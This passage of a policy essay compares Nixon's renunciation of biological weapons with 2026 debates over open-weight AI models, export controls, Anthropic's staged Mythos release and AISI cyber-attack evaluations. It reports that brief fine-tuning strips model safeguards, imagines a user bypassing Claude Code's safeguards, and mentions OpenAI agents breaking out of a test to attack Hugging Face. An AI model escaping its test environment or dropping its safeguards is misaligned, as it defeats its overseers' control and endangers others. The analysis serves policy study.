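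Meselson thought this was a strong reason to stop. The United States could afford hydrogen bombs and most countries couldn't, so if it developed a cheap alternative, it would be spending money to remove its own advantage. He later told Rezek, an editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that the longer memorandum prepared for Nixon included the concern that an American programme would be incompatible with preventing proliferation, especially to states that had no other means of mass destruction.

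American abstention could make biological weapons less attractive to other states in several ways. Research by a rich country makes the weapons cheaper for others to develop. Soon after the Second World War, the American government let scientists from its programme publish papers on choosing, preparing and spreading agents. A state that abandons offensive work has fewer such discoveries to leak or publish. It can also campaign against the weapons without obvious hypocrisy, and other governments may notice that the country with the most experience of them didn't think they were worth keeping.

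Meselson considers the decision to have biological weapons the main obstacle, because simple ones are not very difficult to make once a government has decided. So *w*, the chance that another state builds the weapon despite American restraint, depends on both technology and whether that state's leaders come to want the weapon. Meselson even avoided publishing warnings about biological weapons, for fear of giving somebody the idea.

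But the American example was least persuasive to the countries he worried about most. Nixon could do without biological weapons partly because he had nuclear ones. A government without nuclear weapons might agree that anthrax was slow and unreliable and still prefer it to having no deterrent. To discourage such a government, the United States needed other countries to help penalize it for having biological weapons.

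### The convention and the secret Soviet programme

State Department historians write that Nixon's announcement was meant to pave the way for agreements on these weapons, and one of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce or keep biological agents except for protective or other peaceful purposes, but the convention provides no inspectors to check that they comply. Negotiators later tried to add inspections. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected the proposed protocol because it doubted that anyone could verify compliance and feared that the protocol would put defensive research and commercial secrets at risk. Meselson thinks the drug industry's trade association had wrongly assumed that its members would object to verification. The head of the drug company Merck told him that he would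 welcome it, but by then the talks had collapsed.

Meselson still thinks a treaty without verification is worth having, for a reason he learned from a former Soviet arms negotiator. In the negotiator's example, most members of a committee of officials favour starting a secret weapons programme, but someone from the foreign ministry asks what would happen to the country's other negotiations if foreigners found out. Without a treaty, the programme would not be a violation, so its discovery would do much less damage to those negotiations.

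The American renunciation did not stop the Soviet Union from expanding its biological weapons programme, which had used germs found in nature since about 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to build a second, larger programme to between 1969 and 1971, and the programme's start to about 1972. Its civilian part, Biopreparat, worked with military scientists to produce strains better suited to war, using the new techniques of genetic engineering. The codename Ferment covered weapons against people, and Ekology covered weapons against animals and plants. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that the scientists produced anthrax resistant to several drugs. It also describes Soviet plans to follow a nuclear attack on American cities with waves of plague to kill the survivors,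 a situation in which the Americans had thought biological weapons redundant.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A team led by Meselson later mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

A senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and began to describe the programme. Documents in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that Soviet leaders debated how to cover it up while Britain and the United States protested. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had violated the convention and ordered an end to it. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials went back to claiming that the programme had been purely defensive.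 Zilinskas believes that parts of it survive.

### Why Moscow carried on

Evidence of Soviet motives is poor. The relevant documents are still classified, and the former Biopreparat employees who have talked were not senior enough to know why the leadership made its decisions. Zilinskas considers the influence of the threats Soviet leaders perceived, the way the state chose new weapons, and the backwardness of Soviet biology. Biologists wanted to catch up in genetic engineering and found that promising weapons was a good way to get money.

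Soviet officials also suspected that the Americans had never stopped, and Wampler lists some grounds for this suspicion. In 1964 the retired head of the American programme claimed that spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could halt a Soviet attack on Western Europe. Nixon's order left room for research into offensive uses, which from a distance might look like a weapons programme. The CIA's forbidden stock became public only in 1975, so it can't explain the original Soviet decision, but it may have helped convince Moscow to continue.

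American intelligence made the suspicion worse by fabricating evidence for it. In their history of the Soviet programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe an operation that falsely implied that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. They call it "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' review, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. One channel for the false information was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general who secretly worked for the Americans. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether the deception had been a little too clever.

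The harm done by the deception depends partly on dates that remain unclear. The review places the operation in the late 1960s, when the United States still had a real programme. In Garthoff's account, Polyakov passed on false reports that American work had continued despite Nixon's renunciation, at about the time Soviet leaders intensified their own work in January 1973. By then they had probably already decided on the second programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas claim only that the deception may have strengthened a belief the Soviets already held.

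If disbelief was the main cause, the renunciation failed because the Soviets could not see that it was real, and more openness might have achieved more. Nixon's advisers warned in the staff summary that a defensive policy would need further decisions to be credible, including how open Fort Detrick should be. But if the main cause was ambitious biologists and a military that already had such weapons, American openness would have made little difference. On the available evidence, both probably contributed, and there is no good way to tell how much each mattered.

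### What restraint bought, and what nobody can know

The Soviet record is strong evidence for anyone who believes that unilateral restraint is futile. America's chief rival signed the treaty, broke it on an enormous scale and did not admit it for twenty years. If biological weapons had been as useful in war as aircraft or tanks, the United States would have been at a serious disadvantage and would not have known how large it was.

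But they weren't, and the United States lost little. It kept its nuclear deterrent and its defensive research, and it no longer had to replace living agents that decayed in storage (16 tons of wheat rust, for example, had cost $800,000 a year). The Soviet Union never used its weapons against the United States. *C*, the first section's term for the cost of going without, was close to zero, so even a slight reduction in the spread of biological weapons elsewhere would have made the renunciation worthwhile.

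Few other states are known to have built arsenals since. Iraq, which had signed the convention but not ratified it, filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War. South Africa ran a smaller secret programme. Meselson told Rezek that no state lacking other strategic weapons had adopted biological weapons as its deterrent, though Iraq comes close to being an exception.

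No one can know whether there would have been more arsenals without the renunciation, and Meselson calls a similar question about the convention very difficult. A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose 20 countries decide independently, and each has a 5 per cent chance of building an arsenal if the United States keeps its weapons and a 3 per cent chance if it gives them up. Renunciation then cuts the expected number of new arsenals from 1 to 0.6, a large benefit for a weapon that could kill so many people. But the chance of exactly one new arsenal is about 38 per cent without the renunciation and 34 per cent with it, so a historian who counted one could hardly tell from that whether the renunciation had helped.

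There is also some evidence that biological weapons would have stayed rare without the renunciation. Terrorists are not parties to conventions, and much of the basic technology has been public since the 1940s, yet Meselson notes that biological attacks by terrorists have been extremely rare. The weapons may appeal to few people. The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 may be a poor example of interest outside government programmes, because the FBI concluded that a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory had sent them.

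The case that restraint helped is stronger when based on the convention than on Nixon's announcement alone. Meselson argues that a continued American programme would have undermined any effort to establish a lasting norm against the weapons. It is hard to imagine the United States leading a campaign to ban a weapon it was still producing. But Britain had already drafted a treaty, so some agreement might have followed even if Nixon had disarmed only when others did.

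### Do autonomous weapons and AI models meet the same conditions?

Restraint was cheap in 1969 because of several facts about biological weapons that do not hold for every dangerous technology.

| Condition in 1969 | Lethal autonomous weapons | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Another weapon already did the job | Sometimes. A pilot can steer a drone until jamming cuts the link. | Rarely. Older models can do some of the work, but less well. |
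| The likely users did not want it | No. Armies are buying them. | No. Companies, governments and the public all want them. |
| Nobody needed to match a rival's weapon | Not always. Only automatic guns can stop some fast attacks. | Often false. A company with a worse model may lose its customers. |
| Useful research could continue without the weapon | Largely. Armies can still test drones and defend against them. | Only in part. The same model can help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker. |

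Autonomous weapons as a whole are therefore a poor match for biological weapons. Software that targets individual people is a closer match, at least while it can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians, because an army gives up less when it renounces a weapon it can't trust. But Meselson's hope of keeping people from thinking about a weapon is no longer realistic for drones, because the war in Ukraine has shown every army how useful they are.

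General-purpose models are an even worse match. A company that stops building them can't persuade its competitors that the models are useless, because customers are paying for them. Particular abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, are easier to give up because few customers have a legitimate need for them. Meselson's point about cost also applies to AI. Developing a dangerous capability may take a lot of money, but if the developer publishes it, the next user can have it for almost nothing.

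## Open-weight models and the charge of accepting the spread

The acceptance argument is most plausible for open-weight models, because anyone who defends their release is defending the spread of capabilities, some of which may be dangerous. By August 2026, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed a letter defending open-weight models. Whether the charge applies to the signatories depends on their reasons for defending these models.

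### Why nobody can take back a published model

A model's weights are a large file of numbers. A company that puts the file online can later delete its own copy, but not the copies other people have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, adds that users can also get around the safeguards the developer built in.

A chatbot that a company runs on its own servers usually has two sets of safeguards. The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it runs separate software that checks what users ask and what the model answers. Somebody who downloads the weights can leave out the separate software. The trained refusals are stored in the weights, like everything else the model has learned, and a little further training, known as fine-tuning, can change them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment by Qi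 and colleagues in which as few as ten examples, costing less than 20 cents, compromised a model's refusals. The British government's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples could remove safeguards within minutes.

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, uses this evidence to argue against restricting open weights. The 20-cent attack was on a closed model that OpenAI let its customers fine-tune, so restricting open weights would leave the same weakness in many commercial products. He is right about the weakness, but the owner of a closed model, unlike the developer of a published one, can refuse a suspicious training job, close the customer's account or stop offering fine-tuning.

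The power to withdraw a model can also hurt the people who rely on it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreigner, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide. A business running an open-weight model on its own computers would have kept its access. The permanence of an open release is dangerous if the model turns out to be harmful, but it protects users of a harmless model when a government or supplier tries to cut them off.

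### The letters of July 2026

The dispute began with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese start-up Moonshot released in July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model's performance approached that of the best American models and alarmed Silicon Valley. Some American officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch. A company can keep its weights secret and still help a competitor catch up, because anyone who can buy its model's answers can train another model on them.

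On 24 July a group of companies including Nvidia, Meta and Amazon replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, keep prices down through competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that keeping advanced AI behind a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They also defend distillation as a normal technique and would use narrower laws against unlawful copying. Their defence of distillation surprised the programmer Simon Willison (Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*).

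OpenAI's position shifted during these weeks. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and pointed out that closed developers stood to benefit from tighter scrutiny. Fortune reports that a day later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing". OpenAI and Google then signed the letter days after its publication.

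Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a separate paper saying that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. He thinks this could happen whether or not the government publishes the weights, and that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its army and security services. He is less worried about misuse by others, though he thinks open weights are potentially riskier in that respect. He also opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

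Amodei instead proposes keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He adds that the tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to agree.

The two sides disagree less than the publicity suggested. Both oppose a ban and accept that a release is permanent. They differ mainly over compulsory testing, which is not among the letter's requests, and over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more.

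Responding to the paper in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) charged the company with wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. That goes too far, since the tests would apply only to the more capable models, but it is partly right. Suppose a closed model and an open one both contain enough knowledge to help someone make a biological weapon. The closed model might pass a test because its owner filters the answers. A sensible examiner would test the open model with its safeguards removed, since a determined attacker would use it that way, and it would fail. Applying the same rule to both could therefore keep the most capable models closed.

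The Next Web quotes a critic who attributed Anthropic's reluctance to its "corporate economic strategy". Anthropic sells access to closed models, but Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and many of the other signatories host open models or build products on them. Nearly everyone in the dispute had a commercial interest, so pointing out one side's motive does little to show which side is right.

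Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, went further on 10 August in a 14-page essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He objected to the idea that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power" and asked the government to relax its approach to distillation and training data, according to Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC*. On the same day Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, which it had distilled from its larger Muse Spark 1.2. It promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2 as well. Zuckerberg accepted some limits, however. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* reports that Meta's independent directors would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.

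### What governments have done since

The American government has mostly sided with the letter. On 4 August the White House told leading AI companies that it would exclude open-weight models from its new programme of safety tests, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The programme is voluntary, so including these models would not have stopped any release, but by excluding them the government loses one chance to learn what they can do before everybody has them. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that regulation would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours.

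In September Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes it as a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The bill would require regular public announcements about those risks, according to Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a hostile account in Chinese state media. Such warnings may steer some businesses away from Chinese models, but they won't deter criminals from using them.

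China then proposed its own limits. Its draft export controls would cover some advanced large models, using criteria that include training with 10²⁶ operations, having two trillion parameters, or ranking in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Shivam explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreigners could still use certain services online, but that the rules might complicate access to the weights. The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November.

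An American law requiring a licence to publish weights might also conflict with the Constitution. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

### Four grounds for opposing a restriction

One ground for releasing a model's weights is that the marginal risk is small. This is often a good argument for a single release, but it can mislead when developers repeat it. Suppose each of ten successive models raises a novice's chance of completing some dangerous task by one percentage point. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to the one before, yet together the models raise the chance by ten points. The bandits in Glover's example could offer much the same excuse, since each took only one bean from every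 bowl. Someone deciding whether to block the tenth model should count only one point, because the other nine models are already out, but someone writing a rule for all ten should count all ten points.

Opponents also argue that foreign releases make an American restriction useless. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. The British institute put the best open models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. An essay in Just Security predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would move the rest of the world onto Chinese models.

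This is the futility argument again. It is strong against a rule that binds only American developers of models that China already matches, but weaker against a rule for a model that is ahead of every foreign one. It also depends on the foreign supply being fixed. A White House official has accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips. If he is right, Moonshot's model, the best-known substitute, depended partly on American hardware, and tighter enforcement of chip controls would slow such substitutes, which is what Amodei wants. China's draft controls might also reduce the supply. A commentary in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States can't risk regulating AI at home because China won't.

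A third ground is that restrictions meant to stop attackers also hinder defenders. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Standard reports that Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because the closed models' limits on cybersecurity work got in the way. The safeguards did obstruct the victim in this case, but the owners of closed models could also fix that by giving trusted defenders fuller access. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

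Gomes makes a broader version of this objection. He argues that if a government restricts access and offers nothing in its place, people move to smuggled chips, foreign suppliers and private copies that nobody monitors. He expects less of this if the government also offers subsidised access to monitored cloud services. He would prefer to let the weights circulate and build checks into the chips that run them, with an international body somewhat like the nuclear inspectorate overseeing the system.

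His evidence shows that people evade controls. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and 69 per cent of organisations in one survey suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. But we can learn little about would-be terrorists from employees who use banned chatbots, and a restriction that many people evade may still stop the least capable people. Checks inside chips would also miss many of the small models that worry Gomes, because those models already run on ordinary computers without such checks.

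The remaining ground is that other measures work better. When someone finds a flaw in a program, its maker can write a patch, and no attacker can then use the flaw against people who install it. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for known dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is. Prosecutors can charge people who misuse a model. All three measures work whether the attacker used an American model or a Chinese one, and the first two work even if the attacker used no AI. A restriction on American weights affects only attackers who would use American models.

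These measures have gaps, though. Hospitals and factories may take months to install a patch, screening fails if some suppliers don't do it, and prosecution comes after the harm and doesn't deter someone who expects to die. Governments need these measures whether or not they restrict open weights. The measures are a reason not to restrict open weights only if a restriction would add too little further protection to justify its drawbacks.

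### When opposition amounts to acceptance

Someone who opposes restricting open weights may foresee the spread of dangerous capabilities, tolerate it or endorse it, depending on what else they believe. A vote against a speed limit outside a school is ambiguous in the same way.

| What the opponent believes | What her opposition amounts to |
|---|---|
| The models add almost nothing to what people can already do. | She doesn't expect the release to spread anything dangerous. |
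| The danger is real, but foreign models will bring it anyway. | She foresees the spread but doesn't think the restriction would affect it. |
| The restriction would work but would do more harm than it prevented. | She tolerates the spread as the lesser harm. |
| Another measure would prevent as much harm at a lower cost. | She accepts neither the spread nor the restriction, provided she supports the other measure. |
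| Only the restriction would work, but cheap and open models matter more. | She tolerates the spread for the sake of the benefits. |
| More people should have the dangerous capability. | She endorses the spread. |

The charge of accepting the spread is fair against someone who thinks that a restriction would work and nothing else would, but that the benefits of openness are worth the danger. She may be right, but she has accepted the spread and should say so. The charge is also true of someone who fears that the restriction would do more harm than the spread, but it leaves out her reason. It is false of someone who sincerely believes that the risk is negligible, that the restriction would be useless or that another measure would be better, even if she is mistaken. She may instead be at fault for being careless about the evidence.

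Sincerity is hard to judge, but a follow-up question helps. Someone who cites Chinese competition should be willing to reconsider if China were bound too, and China's draft export controls make this less hypothetical than it was in July. Someone who prefers DNA screening should be willing to make it compulsory and pay for it. If they are unwilling, the reason they gave was not their real one.

The July letter admits that the risks are real and argues mostly from defence and the dangers of concentration. By its own account, then, it tolerates some spread to avoid something worse. Zuckerberg goes further. He wants very powerful AI to be widely distributed, so he endorses proliferation in the neutral sense of more people having the capability, though this doesn't mean he endorses attacks. But a general-purpose model can't easily give everybody the useful knowledge without the harmful knowledge,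 so he needs either a way to separate the two or a reason to tolerate the harmful part.

Whether the charge applies also depends on which restriction a person opposes. A commentator in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but says open models should not be exempt from duties to reduce risk. Amodei holds a similar view. He opposes a ban but has spent years warning about the danger, and the charge would apply to him too if opposing any restriction meant accepting the spread.

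### Do supporters of restrictions accept concentrated power?

The same kind of argument can be made against supporters of restrictions. One can argue that without open-weight models, a few companies and governments will control advanced AI, that publishing the weights would prevent this, and that anyone who wants to restrict publication therefore accepts concentrated power. Supporters of restrictions can avoid this conclusion in the same ways that opponents can avoid the conclusion that they accept the spread of dangerous capabilities, and they have to meet the same standard.

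She might say that restrictions would add little to the existing concentration. Gomes cites Epoch AI figures that put about three-quarters of the world's large-scale AI computing power in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. Publishing a model's weights doesn't change where those computers are, and Hedlin notes that some open models need specialised hardware. But smaller models run on ordinary computers, and a government or university that can't train a model can still adapt one. A restriction would make a large difference to these users.

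A supporter of restrictions might instead prefer another remedy for concentration, such as competition law or public computing centres. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading companies the exemption from competition law that they want in order to cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. A supporter who rejects every such remedy is tolerating concentration, just as an opponent of restrictions who rejects DNA screening is tolerating the spread.

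Amodei supports chip controls because he wants the United States to keep more powerful AI than China has. He therefore endorses an unequal distribution between countries rather than merely tolerating it, and he gives his reasons openly. His testing proposal, by contrast, needn't concentrate power if it exempts less capable models, though lawyers at Mishcon de Reya warn that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers. Anthony Aguirre, who replied to Zuckerberg's essay in Fortune, avoids part of the problem by asking governments to pause advanced AI altogether, which would require the closed companies to stop as well.

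### Smith's weapons in everyone's hands and Thompson's answer

The economics writer Noah Smith worries about both dangers. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, written during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, he argues that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, will soon be more powerful than any gun, and that companies are giving them to the whole public without licences or central control. Americans can own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun, he points out, and nobody applies a similar limit to agents. He also compares agents with cars, which people can use to kill but which society allows because it would be much poorer without them. He suspects the real reason agents aren't regulated is that nobody has yet used one for a terrible attack.

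Smith imagines an angry teenager who bypasses the safeguards on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and tells it to design a deadlier form of Covid and find a laboratory to make it. For the attack to succeed, the safeguards must fail, the design must work, and a laboratory must fill the order without asking who wants it or why. Claude is a closed model, so a restriction on open weights wouldn't have prevented the attack, though with an open-weight model the teenager wouldn't have had to evade Anthropic's monitoring. The example is a better argument for checking laboratory orders and testing all capable models than for restricting open weights alone.

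Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that proliferation is unavoidable and that the best response is more AI. The first claim is convincing for models that are already public. For a model that only one or two companies can build, it is a prediction whose truth depends partly on what those companies and their governments do. The case for more AI depends on defenders gaining at least as much from it as attackers, which may be true for software but not for disease. Even if every capability eventually spreads, a delay could give defenders time to prepare.

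In a passage that Smith quotes, Thompson also argues that the United States can't tolerate a private company with AI powerful enough to form "an independent power structure". Smith agrees, because a state needs a monopoly on force. This position is hard to reconcile with the belief that everyone will have powerful AI anyway. Wide distribution would make it harder for one company to rival the government, but it could also give thousands of small groups the means to do serious damage. If AI becomes comparable to a nuclear weapon, a state that fears one private owner would have little reason to feel safer when ownership is widespread.

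### Comparing the harms with those of autonomous weapons

Smith calls agents weapons. Some opponents of lethal autonomous weapons see open-weight models as the same problem on a larger scale. How far the comparison holds depends on what an attacker needs besides the model.

A cyberattack needs the least besides the model, which can find a weakness and write the code to exploit it. The attacker also needs a computer and an internet connection. Wide distribution therefore comes closest here to giving everyone a weapon. Major governments already employ skilled hackers, so the biggest change may be for criminals and small groups who could never hire them. The usual harm is theft or disruption, which people can often repair, although an attack on a hospital or a power grid can kill. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first, which helps most where patches reach users quickly and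 least with old equipment that nobody maintains.

*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that between June and August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their advanced models often showed more biological expertise than human experts. But a person who gets good advice from a model can still fail at the laboratory bench, because biology takes practical skill as well as knowledge.

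Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices, who attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group. With groups of roughly equal size, that is about four people compared with five. The models didn't make most novices competent virologists.

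The trial is weaker evidence that the models gave no help. With so few successes in either group, it would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance. The models tested are also now old. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its assessment concerns skilled groups, not novices. As of October 2026, no published laboratory trial had given novices the newer models.

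Better evidence on novices matters because the possible harm is so large. Amodei worries that a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to produce and deliver. If he is right, giving everyone the same model would help attackers more than defenders. An autonomous drone attacks one target and is spent, but an infection can also spread to people the attacker never chose. Armies had little use for such a weapon in 1969, so the people to worry about may be those who don't care whom they kill.

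Armed force depends least on open frontier models. The drones in Ukraine use small vision models, so restricting the most capable language models would hardly affect them. Small groups can build a few such drones, and a reader of Smith's essay observed that the century's leading new weapon came from the hobby of flying model aircraft. But invading a country or controlling a population with drones takes thousands of them, along with explosives, factories, trained crews and a chain of command, which a group can't get by downloading a model.

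States already have most of these things and can train their own models in secret, so a government that wants a weapon that hunts people can build one even if every frontier model stays closed. An open model may make some military planning or surveillance cheaper, as Patel expects, but supporting open-weight models is still consistent with wanting a ban on weapons that hunt people.

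## Claude Mythos Preview and the time that withholding buys

The most modest benefit claimed for withholding an AI model is delay. In April 2026, Anthropic sought such a delay by giving Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software, first to organisations that maintain the software everyone else relies on. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), predicted that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", so the fact that other companies would build such a model anyway is not an objection to the plan. The plan worked if defenders had time to repair a good deal of software before that happened, and if withholding the model gave them some of that time.

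### Who had the model and who had to wait

On 7 April Anthropic named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations. It promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners accessed the model through Anthropic's service or a cloud provider's, so they had no copy of it and Anthropic could end their access.

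Anthropic withheld the model because the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The developers had fixed that flaw before the announcement. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic feared more large-scale AI-driven attacks within the year. Anthropic says the aim is to give defenders "a head start".

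Access then widened in stages.

| Date in 2026 | What became available | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Eleven launch partners and over 40 other organisations |
| April | GPT-5.5, from OpenAI | The public |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations, once they met Anthropic's security requirements |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5, with cybersecurity tasks blocked | The public |
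| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards | Selected defenders and infrastructure providers |
| 6 October | Anthropic's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with less blocking | Security professionals who qualify for one of three tiers |

Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public nine weeks after the launch, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). The release left out the capabilities that had worried Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the public model, Fable 5, passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that it went first to Project Glasswing, which by then had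 roughly 200 partners. Anthropic therefore withheld the whole model for two months, and has withheld its hacking skills from the general public for much longer.

The American export order of 12 June made Anthropic switch off both new models. The government had apparently learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had turned up only a few minor flaws, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do as much. This argument of low marginal risk was awkward for a company that had withheld a model because nothing else was so dangerous. The two positions are compatible because spotting a simple flaw is much easier than building a working attack on a difficult one, so whether a substitute exists depends on the task.

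### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack rather than use a single skill. The network has about 20 computers, and an attacker who is already inside must complete 32 steps to take over all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, weakly defended systems.

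In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* described the two models as equals, which would mean a public substitute had arrived within weeks.

That was true of the version AISI had tested first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early comparisons used an internal version of Mythos Preview, while the partners had received a much stronger one. The gap between 6 and 3 finishes doesn't prove that the versions differ, because ten attempts are very few. Two models that each had a 45 per cent chance of finishing an attempt would differ by three or more finishes about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also finished AISI's second simulated network,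 Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had finished it.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It estimated that the version of Mythos Preview given to partners was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (range 3 to 13), and that GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead (range 1 to 5). Both models appeared in April, so OpenAI was behind Anthropic by four or five months of ordinary progress. The ranges are wide, but most likely buyers could get a partial substitute for Mythos Preview almost at once, though not a full one.

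### How far behind the open-weight models were

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so defenders have more reason to worry about when one catches up than about a closed competitor like GPT-5.5. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking that AISI had tested. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, compared GLM-5.2 with closed models across many subjects, and Signal and Syntax summarises CAISI's earlier result for V4-Pro.

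| Open-weight model | Evaluator and test | Closed model it resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| V4-Pro | AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| V4-Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, general ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
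| V4-Pro | CAISI, general ability | Not named | About 8 months |

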